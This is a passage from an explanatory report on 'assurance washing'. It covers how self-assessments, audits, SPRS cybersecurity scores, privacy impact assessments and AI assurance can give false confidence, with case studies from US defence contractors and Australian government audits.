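# Assurance washing and false confidence from self-assessment tools

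## What self-assessments, audits and certificates can each establish

In a self-assessment, an organisation evaluates itself or a system it is responsible for. Companies and public bodies assess themselves on computer security, privacy, sustainability and, increasingly, the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they build or buy. This costs less than bringing in an inspector. The people who fill in the form usually know the organisation better than an inspector would, but they also have the most to gain from a good result.

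Customers, investors and regulators use self-assessments, audits and certificates to decide whom to trust. They want assurance, which means evidence-based grounds for relying on someone else's claim. Some assessments provide a good deal of assurance and others almost none, and the name rarely shows which, because a company can call the same exercise an assessment, a review or an audit. It therefore helps to start with what each instrument is and who carries it out.

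### Four common instruments

A self-assessment questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about itself. Canada's federal government has one for automated decision systems, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* explains that the answers determine a system's impact level, which can trigger duties such as peer review or human intervention. Officials complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers still match what they built.

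A maturity model is a scale of levels, from improvised to well managed, on which an organisation places its practices. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a "maturity matrix" that sets out good practice for each stage of an AI system's life. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They wrote it for outside experts but think a qualified internal team could use it equally well. They acknowledge that, as with most maturity models, they assume good process leads to good outcomes and do not try to prove it.

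A scoring dashboard is software that turns answers into a number or a colour and keeps it on display. FutureFeed's *SPRS (NIST 800-171) Scoring* explains how one such product calculates a US defence contractor's security score, weighting each control (a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a second login factor) at 1, 3 or 5 points. The calculation adds no evidence that the controls work, so if the contractor wrongly marked a control as working, the score will be wrong too.

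An external rating is a score that an outside firm gives an organisation, whether or not the organisation asked for it. A familiar example is the ESG rating, a score for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct or exposure. But much of the information the rater uses may come from what the company has published about itself.

### First, second and third parties

The most settled vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), joint standard 17000 of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed.

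| Party | Who does the work | Example | Name for a statement that the requirements are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The organisation that provides the object, or is the object | A company's internal audit | Declaration |
| Second | Someone with a user's interest in the object | A purchaser inspecting a supplier | None |
| Third | Someone independent of the provider and with no user's interest | An independent certification body | Certification |

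A consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its direction is still doing first-party work, however reputable the consultant, because the company controls the audit. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent the users.

In the same vocabulary, an audit is a process in which the auditor obtains relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively to determine how far requirements set beforehand are met. The auditor doesn't have to be an outsider, so a company that says it passed an audit may have audited itself. An attestation, which may follow the audit, is a statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. It is called a declaration when the organisation issues it about itself and a certification when a third party issues it.

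A declaration establishes that an organisation was willing to make a claim in its own name, which has some value where a false claim carries a penalty. A certificate establishes more, because an independent body has assessed whether the requirements are met, but it applies only within a stated scope. ISO/IEC add that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee. Neither a declaration nor a certificate shows that the requirements were the right ones, so a firm can hold a sound certificate for a standard that leaves out its main risk.

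People outside the standards world use these terms more loosely, especially in AI. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party, so a colleague from another department would qualify under their definition but not under ISO's. They also reserve "audit" for the examination of outcomes and use "assurance" for work that covers the process too. The German Marshall Fund paper uses "second-party audit" when a company contracts with an auditor for a report, whereas in ISO's scheme the second party is on the customer's side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI, includes independence and access to non-public information in its definition of such an audit. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor quoted in *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) from the English accountancy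 body ICAEW, says that even "AI assurance" has no fixed definition. Anyone who finds one of these terms in a company's report therefore has to check who did the work and who controlled it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Independent assessors also differ in how much evidence they gather. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains the two levels accountants use by reference to ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the information is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner gathers less evidence and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the information is seriously wrong. Some risk remains at either level, so absolute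 assurance does not exist.

The IAASB, which sets these standards, explains in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that an audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. ISSA 5000, its new standard for sustainability information, keeps both levels and replaces ISAE 3000 for such work from December 2026 (IAASB, 2025).

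Companies mostly buy limited assurance, which is much cheaper than reasonable assurance. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a research group at Oxford's Saïd Business School reviewed the sustainability reports published in 2020 and 2021 by companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock market. Of these companies, 73 had sought some assurance, but only a handful had paid for reasonable assurance, sometimes for only part of their data.

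A level of assurance describes the auditor's confidence in a finding, not the quality of what the auditor found. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, test it from outside and accept many of the company's written statements. They may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. At the highest, several independent teams verify continuously and look for active deception. According to the paper, only the lowest level was achievable immediately when it was published in January 2026.

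### A worked example: the SPRS score

American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their results go into a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), and are called SPRS scores.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets the scoring rule. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet. It loses 5 for failing to limit access to authorised users, because that opens the whole network. It loses only 3 for failing to encrypt information on a mobile device, because the damage stays on the device. It loses 1 for a lapse with a limited or indirect effect, such as reusing old user identifiers too soon.

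The range follows from the weights, which are still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in 2026. There are 42 requirements worth 5 points each, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1. Two more, on multifactor login and encryption, lose the contractor 3 points each if partly in place and 5 if absent. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because a contractor without one gets no score. A contractor with only the plan would lose 210 + 42 + 51 + 10 = 313 points and score -203.

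So the score is not a percentage, though it looks like one near the top. A contractor that misses 22 of the five-point requirements has met 88 of the 110 and scores 0. Another that misses all 51 of the one-point requirements has met only 59 and scores 59. A control that a contractor has rolled out to three quarters of its systems normally counts as missing. But a temporary deficiency counts as met if the contractor is properly working to fix it, and so does a permanent exception that the plan describes.

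The SPRS score is a good first example because the Department of Defense attached a confidence label to it. Contractors carry out a "Basic" assessment themselves, and its confidence label is "Low" for the stated reason that the contractor generated the score. In a "Medium" assessment, trained department staff review the security plan. In a "High" assessment, they also examine evidence that the controls exist, such as recent scan results or a demonstration of the login system. (In ISO's terms, these staff are a second party because the department is the customer.) All three assessments use the same scale, so only the label distinguishes a self-assessed 110 from a 110 given after an on-site inspection. The label doesn't indicate the score's age, and a US government *NIST Requirement Notice* accepts a Basic assessment up to three years old unless the solicitation asks for a more recent one.

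### Assurance washing and its relatives

A contractor that quotes its Basic score as though the Pentagon had confirmed it is doing what could be called assurance washing. The term has no settled definition, but here it means presenting or treating an assessment as a stronger reason for reliance than its evidence supports, whether deliberately or by mistake. The result is false confidence, the amount by which a person's confidence in a claim exceeds what the evidence justifies. Both can occur even when the claim is true. The contractor may have all 110 requirements in place, but the customer's only evidence is the contractor's own assessment.

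This report includes honest mistakes in "assurance washing" because a customer who relies on an empty result is equally exposed whether the supplier lied or blundered. The drawback is that "washing" normally implies an accusation.

The closest documented relative of assurance washing is audit washing. Goodman and Trehu (2022) write in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* that laws and companies use "audit" for anything from an internal questionnaire to a rigorous independent examination, while the public takes it to mean something like a financial audit. An inadequate audit then gives false assurance that a firm complies with norms and laws, and the firm takes credit for work it has not done. In the German Marshall Fund version of the paper, they argue that an audit means little until it specifies who conducts it, what it examines, its objective, and its methods and standards.

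Their cases show what happens when one of these is missing. Google had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period courts had ruled against Google in cases suggesting it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals, so the "how" was weak. HireVue, which sells AI for hiring, marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the result. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit had credible, critical auditors and an 89-page report, but it had no predetermined standard, and nothing obliged the company to act on it.

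Goodman and Trehu's argument is more about how clearly an audit is specified than about whether an outsider conducts it. They allow that self-audit might be sufficient where the legal standard is clear, as with a proposed Washington, DC law against discriminatory algorithms. They also concede that audits have drawbacks that better specification would not remove. Any standard an audit uses can become a ceiling for performance, and auditing a hiring tool built on bad science may give it undeserved respectability. Their four questions are therefore a minimum. An assessment that leaves one of them open gives an outsider little to rely on, but an assessment that answers all four can still reach the wrong conclusion.

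Audit washing is narrower than assurance washing, which also covers questionnaires, dashboards and ratings that nobody called an audit, and sound audits that someone oversells. Both differ from "AI washing", which Protzmann, in *AI Washing and the Law*, describes as exaggerating or misrepresenting a product's AI capabilities. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of a company that adds a basic ready-made model, with no effect on the outcome, to justify the AI label. AI washing misrepresents what a product does, but a company can describe its AI accurately and still overstate how well anyone has checked it.

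### Deception, self-deception and over-reading

Assurance washing happens in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

An organisation may deceive others by presenting a result as reliable when it knows the evidence is weak, for instance by advertising an independent audit when the auditors were not at arm's length. Some defence contractors have reported SPRS scores far above what their systems justified. Penalties and outside checks are the natural response.

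An organisation may also deceive itself. Penalties do less to prevent this, because nobody involved believes they are lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. It also says that safety staff at AI companies may have to narrow the scope of a review or sign it off early to meet a product deadline. The managers who receive the result can sincerely believe it when they pass it on.

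A reader may also infer more than anyone claimed. The credit-reporting company Experian hired the accountants PwC to give limited assurance on its sustainability figures and printed eleven pages of them. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, very small print showed that PwC had verified only the four figures marked with a superscript "A". CFA Institute's *Sustainability Reporting* (2024) article warns that the word "assurance" alone may give investors a false sense of security, and experiments have since tested how readers understand the different levels of assurance. The same mistake occurs with AI. A developer runs many models and versions at once, so a favourable finding about its best-known product can be true and still mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company.

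Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. The private equity group 3i stated in its 2020 sustainability report that a verifier had checked its emissions to a "reasonable" level of assurance, but the level in the verifier's letter was "limited". The same discrepancy appeared in 2021, and the 2022 report corrected it. The researchers who found it could not establish whether it was misinformation or a copying error, and an investor reading the 2020 report would have had even less information.

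### From question to publication

An assessment passes through six steps. First, someone writes the questions, which determine what the result can cover. Staff then answer them, influenced by what they know and by their incentives. A rule combines the answers into a score. Someone may then check the answers against evidence. A manager, buyer or regulator reads the score and decides how much confidence it deserves. Finally, the organisation publishes the score in words and graphics that may omit its qualifications.

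The order matters because later steps rarely fix problems in earlier ones. If the questions omit a risk, checking the answers carefully will not reveal it. The last step can also mislead people even when the earlier ones were done well. A contractor may answer all 110 requirements honestly, earn a score of 110, receive the "Low" confidence label given to self-assessments, and then print the score in a sales brochure without the label.

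## Writing questions that can change a decision

Privacy officers have been questioning their colleagues about new projects since the mid-1990s, and researchers have since asked many of these officers whether the answers made any difference. The officers' main tool is the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a structured examination of how a project may harm people's privacy, carried out before or during the design. A hospital planning a patient app, for example, would write down what data the app collects and why, what could go wrong for patients, and how it will address those risks. If the hospital does this early, it can still drop a feature or the whole app, whereas an assessment done a week before launch will mostly just describe the app.

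### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), turned privacy impact assessments (PIAs) from a largely voluntary practice into a legal duty when it began to apply in 2018. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The regulation calls this a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but researchers often study DPIAs and PIAs together.

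Article 35 lists three cases in particular: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National regulators can add others. The UK kept the same article in its own version of the law. There, the section headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* requires an assessment to at least describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks.

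Under Article 36, an organisation that finds a high risk it cannot sufficiently reduce must consult the regulator before going ahead. But the organisation itself judges how much risk remains, so a team that rates the remaining risk as "medium" has no duty to consult. The team may also have a motive to choose that rating, since it avoids a possible delay. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries. One of them, a Dutch adviser, complained of long delays caused by staff shortages at the regulator. Only three of the 26 discussed consulting a regulator under this rule.

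Most organisations have written their own forms or adapted a national regulator's. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted a common form for public consultation, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The board published it in April with a plain-language explainer, introduced in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, the consultation ran until 9 June, and the draft is a baseline that every EU regulator should readily accept. Wairimu and colleagues, who were still citing the consultation page in October, call the template a starting point but doubt that a common form will make assessors judge risks alike.

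The template ends by requiring the organisation to decide whether to abandon the project, consult the regulator, approve the project, or approve it on stated conditions. Earlier fields cover the completion date, what the assessors left out and why, and the views of the people affected (or the reason for not seeking them). For each safeguard, the organisation ticks "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented" and discusses whether the measure is effective, but it doesn't have to attach a test result. It can also approve a project based on safeguards that are still "planned", and it doesn't have to explain its final decision.

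### Assessments that came too late or stayed on paper

Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, reviewed 45 publications on how organisations use these assessments. Of these, 43 report benefits and 39 report problems, so at least 37 report both.

A recurring complaint is that assessments come too late. Jennifer Stoddart, then Canada's privacy commissioner, wrote in 2012 of assessments done after the fact, or so late that any changes were limited and costly. Another author in the review found that an assessment is of little use once the organisation has fixed the design and spent most of the money. The complaint persists under the GDPR. Five of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 said that assessments are mostly an afterthought.

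Other assessments only documented the project. Practitioners in a 2020 European focus-group study described finishing assessments as standard practice and then putting them "on a shelf". One consultant in the 2025 interviews also said that the completed document is set aside and forgotten. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied assessments in US government agencies, linked such ceremonial assessments to outside mandates. An organisation required to produce an assessment can do so to look legitimate while changing as little as possible. However, they interviewed only four people at the Department of Homeland Security, and evidence from systematic audits is even scarcer. A Dutch study of 14 data protection officers found that organisations did little or no auditing of their finished assessments.

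A poor assessment can therefore pass unnoticed. Twelve of the 26 professionals told Wairimu and colleagues that they had no explicit criterion for a good one. Nine said they looked at completeness, for instance whether the document answered all the questions. One participant, a Belgian researcher, pointed out that a template can require people to enter a legal basis for using the data but can't ensure that it's the right one. Eleven participants discussed checking whether the promised safeguards exist. Six follow up, four have little or no view of what happens or take no part in it, and one negotiates audit rights for independent auditors.

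None of this shows how often an assessment changes a project. Wairimu and colleagues included a question about that in their interview guide, but they don't report a count of the answers. They also recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied on participants' accounts of their own work. Only four of the studies that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed used surveys, and many of the interview studies included little detail about data collection or analysis.

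### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, developed a theory that helps explain why organisations keep producing assessments that change nothing. She wrote about Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) explains her theory and applies it to privacy.

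The process starts with an ambiguous law. Companies' compliance staff interpret it, and they tend to treat it as a source of legal risk to their employer. They respond with measures that look lawful, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a training course or an internal complaints procedure. As these measures spread from company to company, employees and managers begin to take them as proof that the employer treats people fairly. Eventually judges also accept them as evidence of compliance, and then defer to company practice on what the law requires. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that the law is supposed to control end up shaping it from within.

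According to Edelman, a complaints procedure can help victims of discrimination if the employer takes it seriously. It becomes "merely symbolic" when it has the appearance of compliance but no substance.

Waldman found signs of the same process in technology companies. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A former engineer thought the privacy team did not want to get in the way of new designs. Of 13 compliance professionals, 11 agreed with an executive who said that the firm documents everything to have a log "when someone comes after us". Waldman also examined one of the assessments from Google's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. It found that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. That finding followed the wording of the commission's order, and the evidence for it was Google's own answers to the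 assessor's questions.

In *Industry Unbound*, a 2021 book based on nearly four years of research, Waldman asks why companies with sincere privacy staff still build intrusive products. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, counts 125 interviews and time in design meetings and company breakrooms. Ohm concludes from the book that companies confine these employees to narrow tasks, and that the employees learn to pick their battles for fear of losing access to decisions. In an interview on the law professor Daniel Solove's blog, Waldman said that technology companies are good at "neutering process into check-box compliance". In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, published in 2022, Waldman argues that people who complete impact assessments get used to thinking that privacy law consists of filling out documents.

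This evidence has limits. The Google recollections date from 2016, before the GDPR applied. A firm may also keep records for its defence, some of which the GDPR requires, and still assess its projects honestly. Ohm describes the book as a corrective to Bamberger and Mulligan's earlier research on corporate privacy officers, which had reached more favourable conclusions. Waldman makes a good case that symbolic compliance happens at large technology companies, but we can't tell from his interviews how common it is elsewhere.

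Edelman's theory is still useful to anyone drafting a questionnaire. "Do you have a privacy policy?" and "Have staff completed the training?" are questions about symbols of compliance. A company can answer yes to many such questions without changing how it handles people's data.

### Evidence that assessments teach staff and change designs

There is better evidence that people learn something from assessments. Studies in the review by Iwaya and colleagues report that assessments raised developers' awareness of privacy and made project members justify the data they wanted to collect. In one study, questions tied to the organisation's context helped staff see what a privacy risk would mean in their work. Of the 24 people who discussed benefits to the organisation in the interviews by Wairimu and colleagues, eleven mentioned compliance and governance, eight a better view of what the organisation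 was doing, and six greater awareness. An American consultant said the main benefit is that managers of large organisations discover what is going on inside them.

There is less evidence of changed designs, but several studies in the review describe teams that could rethink a feature because the warning came while changes were still easy to make. A British adviser told Wairimu and colleagues that the team would stop a project if all of it turned out to be high-risk, and a Polish head of privacy described blocking activities whose risks were too high. A Brazilian participant's organisation, by contrast, could let a project go ahead with unfinished safeguards and formally accept the risk in the meantime.

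All these accounts come from people who run assessments or design methods for them, so they probably overstate how useful assessments are. But they are consistent with the complaints about lateness and shelved reports. The assessments that changed something came early, and someone had the authority to act on them. The Dutch study of 14 officers also found that assessments improved when the important people had to sign them. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that quality depends less on the template than on whether the assessment is part of how the organisation makes decisions. Good questions matter, but only if the assessment starts before launch.

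### What makes a question informative

One American consultant in those interviews gave an example of a bad question. A short screening form may ask whether a project uses personal data, and a team can avoid the full assessment by saying no, perhaps because it doesn't realise what counts as personal. The consultant preferred to ask about specific kinds of data, such as names or biometric data, which are harder to overlook.

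A useful question has a possible failing answer that unsound projects are more likely to give than sound ones. Suppose that 95% of sound projects and 90% of unsound ones would answer yes to "Do you have a privacy policy?" A reader who initially put the chance that a project was sound at 50% should raise that to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, after a yes. Now suppose the question instead asks for the result of a test that 80% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones would pass. A pass should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. These percentages are invented, but in general a yes is weak evidence that a project is sound if nearly all projects, sound or unsound, can give it.

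The question should also specify the evidence that the answer must rest on. Otherwise the respondent decides what counts as evidence, and a reviewer has nothing to check. For example, a respondent can answer "Is the data secure?" with just an opinion, so it is better to ask for the latest access log, which may contradict that opinion.

Questions need to specify a scope and date because systems change. An answer about a pilot in one office may not hold for the whole company, and one about last year's software may not hold for this year's. Under the EDPB template, a change in the processing or its context is a reason for a new assessment, but nobody can spot such a change if the old answer doesn't specify what it covered.

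Finally, someone must be required to act on a bad answer. If the project will go ahead whatever the answer, even an accurate answer can't affect the decision. The simplest safeguard is to write down, before anyone answers, which result would stop or delay the project and who would stop it. Once a poor result is in, a team that wants to launch will find reasons to accept it.

### Three questions about a recruitment tool

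A hypothetical retailer plans to use AI software to rank job applications. The plan would probably require an assessment under Article 35, since the software evaluates people automatically and the ranking affects who gets a job. The retailer's draft questionnaire contains the three questions on the left of the table.

| Draft question | Rewritten question | Action on a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool use only the data it needs? | For each item that version 3.2 reads from an application, which requirement of the job does it help to assess? Attach the list of items from the test system. | The system's owner switches off every item that has no link to the job before launch. |
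| Have you tested the tool for bias? | When version 3.2 ranked last year's applications for store jobs, what share of women and of men reached the shortlist? Attach the counts. | If the lower share is less than 80% of the higher, the head of recruitment postpones the launch. |
| Does a human make the final decision? | In the March pilot, of the 20 strong applications that we placed below the cut-off, how many did recruiters rescue? Attach the log. | If they rescued fewer than 15, the head of recruitment bans use of the cut-off, and recruiters read every application. |

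The project team could answer yes to all three draft questions in a minute. The rewritten questions take longer to answer, and the tool may fail any of them.

The applicant's home address will probably fail the first question. It has little to do with whether someone can run a till, and it may reveal a lot about their background. The team may reply that the address shows who lives near the store, which at least gives a reviewer a specific claim to dispute.

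On the second, suppose 600 women and 800 men applied last year, and the tool shortlists 90 of the women and 160 of the men. The rates are 15% and 20%, a ratio of 0.75. This is below the 80% line, so the launch waits. The team could truthfully have answered yes to the draft question, because it did test for bias. The 80% line is only an illustration, and the retailer would have to defend its own threshold, preferably one it chose before seeing the numbers. A failing result doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, since the applicants may have differed in experience, but someone has to find out whether it does before the tool affects real people.

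The third question needs the planted applications because an ordinary log is ambiguous. If recruiters overturned only a few of the tool's rankings, the tool may be very good, or the recruiters may be approving whatever it suggests. Planting applications that experienced recruiters have already judged strong helps to distinguish these cases. With only twenty planted applications, the difference between 14 and 16 rescues means little, but a result of two would be hard to attribute to chance.

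But precise questions cover only what their author thought of. The second question would miss a tool that treats men and women alike but marks down disabled applicants. The retailer should therefore keep at least one open question, such as the Polish head of privacy's question about what the worst case would be and what would happen then. The retailer could also show the draft to some applicants, which few organisations seem to do. Eleven of the participants in the study by Wairimu and colleagues said the people whose data is at stake rarely or never take part.

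The retailer can't ask every question this carefully, though. One participant, discussing proposals to merge several kinds of assessment into one, warned that people won't answer a thousand questions in a spreadsheet. The retailer would do better to save the demanding questions for the few cases where the answer could stop the launch, and to cut any question whose answer nobody would act on.

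## Answering accurately, and how often organisations fail to

A precise question helps only if someone answers it correctly. In cybersecurity, inspectors sometimes repeat an organisation's self-assessment using the same questions and scale. If nothing else has changed in between, the difference between the two results shows how wrong the organisation was about itself.

### Two defence contractors

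One of the widest gaps on public record between a company's own score and an official one is at LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, that managed inventory and facilities for the US Navy. In October 2021 it gave itself an SPRS score of 110, the maximum. In February 2024 a Defense Department assessment centre completed an assessment that scored it at -170, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026).

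A score of -170 means that LOGZONE had lost 280 of the 313 points a contractor can lose, so the requirements it met were worth at most 33 points. Even if each of those was worth only one point, the company had failed at least 76 of the 110 requirements.

In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims under the False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly billing the government on false grounds. The government alleged that the company invoiced the Navy while knowing that it didn't meet the security requirements. The claims are allegations only, and there has been no determination of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

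The two scores were 28 months apart, so they don't prove that the 110 was wrong when LOGZONE reported it. Security decays as staff leave and companies add equipment. But for decay alone to explain the drop, at least 76 working controls would have had to fail or disappear in that time, which is hard to believe. The government also alleged that the shortfall went back to May 2021, five months before the company gave itself full marks.

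The case of MORSECORP (MORSE), a contractor for the Army and Air Force, leaves less room for doubt because the company admitted the main facts when it settled for $4.6 million in 2025. MORSE had reported a score of 104 in 2021. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better Or MORSE* (2025), the company's head of security alleged that he saw violations within weeks of arriving and reported them to senior executives, including the chief executive. In July 2022, MORSE hired an outside consultant, whose analysis produced a score of -142. MORSE left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its security.

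MORSE also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. A contractor without a plan gets no score, so MORSE probably should not have reported one.

We can't tell from these two cases how common such gaps are. The MORSE case started with a whistleblower and the LOGZONE case with a disastrous government assessment, and a contractor who reported 100 but deserved 95 would not be sued. The cases do show that a self-assessed score can be badly wrong for a year or more without anyone outside the company noticing. To find out how often scores are wrong, we need assessments of organisations that nobody had accused of anything.

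### Audits of whole groups of agencies

Australian auditors have carried out several such checks. New South Wales required its agencies to rate themselves every year on 20 mandatory security requirements, using a five-level maturity scale. They also had to rate themselves on the Essential Eight, a federal list of basic protections such as prompt software updates, backups and multifactor login. The state's auditors examined the ratings of the nine agencies that lead the main areas of government, including Health, Education and Treasury. According to the NSW Audit Office's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*, the auditors interviewed the staff who ran the controls, read policies and risk registers, and looked at technical settings.

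All nine agencies had overstated their maturity on at least one of the 20 requirements, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven couldn't produce evidence for their Essential Eight ratings. According to the trade publication FST Media, the audit also found that two agencies had reported having an approved cyber security plan when they didn't have one.

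All nine agencies could have overstated their ratings and still got most of their answers right, because an agency was counted if the evidence failed to support its rating on even one requirement. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being too high, an agency that gave 20 answers would have an 88% chance of overstating at least one (1 - 0.9^20). An unsupported rating also isn't always false, since an agency may have a working control but poor records of it. The missing plans are a clearer failure, because an approved plan is a document that either exists or doesn't.

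Only five of the state's 104 agencies rated themselves at level three or above on all the mandatory requirements. At level three, an organisation documents a practice and follows it consistently. The nine agencies that the auditors examined overstated their maturity even though low ratings were normal across the state, so readers can't assume that a modest score is an honest one.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has made similar checks on the federal government. In one, covered by iTnews in *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*, it compared the 2019-20 self-assessments of 18 large departments and agencies with their evidence, concentrating on their main finance and personnel systems. Five had rated themselves at the required level, "managing", which meant implementing four mandatory protections from the Essential Eight and considering the other four. Only one of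 the five had appropriate evidence. The others provided either no evidence or evidence that didn't support the rating.

Some of the 13 agencies that had given themselves a lower rating turned out to have met the requirements. The agencies attributed these differences to how they had interpreted the scope and intent of the rules. So the mistakes went in both directions, which one wouldn't expect if agencies were only trying to look good.

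The previous year's check had also found only one agency at the "managing" level. It seems safe to say that most of the agencies claiming the target in the later year couldn't back it up. But four out of five isn't a reliable general error rate, because five claims are too few and the wording of the requirements is open to dispute.

More recent figures cover more agencies but come mostly from the agencies themselves. *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, in the trade magazine IDM, says that 92% of 100 federal entities reported "effective" overall compliance with the government's protective security rules for 2024-25. A separate government report found that only 22% of entities had reached Maturity Level 2 on all of the Essential Eight, although that level has been mandatory since July 2022. The first figure covers six areas of security, including how agencies classify and share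 information, while the second counts only agencies that reached the required level on all eight technical protections. A minister who saw only the 92% could think the government's computers were better protected than they are.

Even the trend in the second figure is hard to interpret. The figure was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) explains that the government made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023, and that the 22% includes credit for measures that agencies substituted for the listed ones.

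Results were worse among the largest agencies. In June 2026 the ANAO reported that only one of 22 had claimed full compliance at Level 2, down from five a year earlier. It said reported maturity can fall because the agency has changed, the requirements have changed, or the agency assesses itself differently. If changes in self-assessment account for much of the drop, some of the earlier claims were probably too generous and the new result is more honest. The published figures can't show whether that is the case.

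The federal government has announced a pilot to verify agencies' self-assessments for 2024-25, partly because of the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment" described in its own report. The UK already uses independent reviewers for this under its GovAssure scheme. In New South Wales, 59% of the agencies that reported in 2024 said they had no independent assurance of their answers, according to the NSW Audit Office's *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025). iTnews had earlier found that the state's cyber office hadn't audited any agency's answers (*Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*).

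### Rising scores and falling confidence

American defence contractors have become less confident in their self-reported cybersecurity scores, even as those scores have risen. In May 2026 Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a firm that helps them meet the Pentagon's security requirements. CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026) reports that the average SPRS score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51, while the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

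CyberSheath has a commercial interest in that reading, since contractors who doubt their own scores may well hire a firm like it. The numbers could still be right, but they can be interpreted in less alarming ways.

The survey's two editions cover different groups of companies. In the latest edition, only contractors that had submitted a score were asked about their confidence, and they made up 67% of the sample, or roughly 200 companies (MeriTalk, 2026). In the previous edition, only 42% had submitted one (CyberSheath, 2025). The 2026 group probably includes many companies that were new to scoring, and these may be less sure of themselves. We can't tell from the survey's averages whether any individual company raised its score or lost confidence.

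Another possibility is that contractors have become more realistic. The average score was -12 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and 94% of contractors were highly confident in their scores. These figures are compatible, because a company can be sure that its security is bad. But many contractors had never shown their evidence to an assessor. If they have since learned how much proof an assessor wants, their confidence may have fallen closer to what it should have been.

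Measuring false confidence requires asking contractors how sure they are and then inspecting their systems, but the survey only asked. Its closest equivalent to an outside check is a question about third-party assessments, which 63% of the contractors that had undergone one said they passed on the first attempt. These companies had prepared, nearly all with outside help, and 37% still didn't pass the first time, so companies that have prepared less have reason to doubt that they would. The pass rate doesn't show how accurate the companies' earlier scores were. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to make such assessments mandatory for many contractors, so most scores will go unchecked for now.

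### Why the answers are wrong

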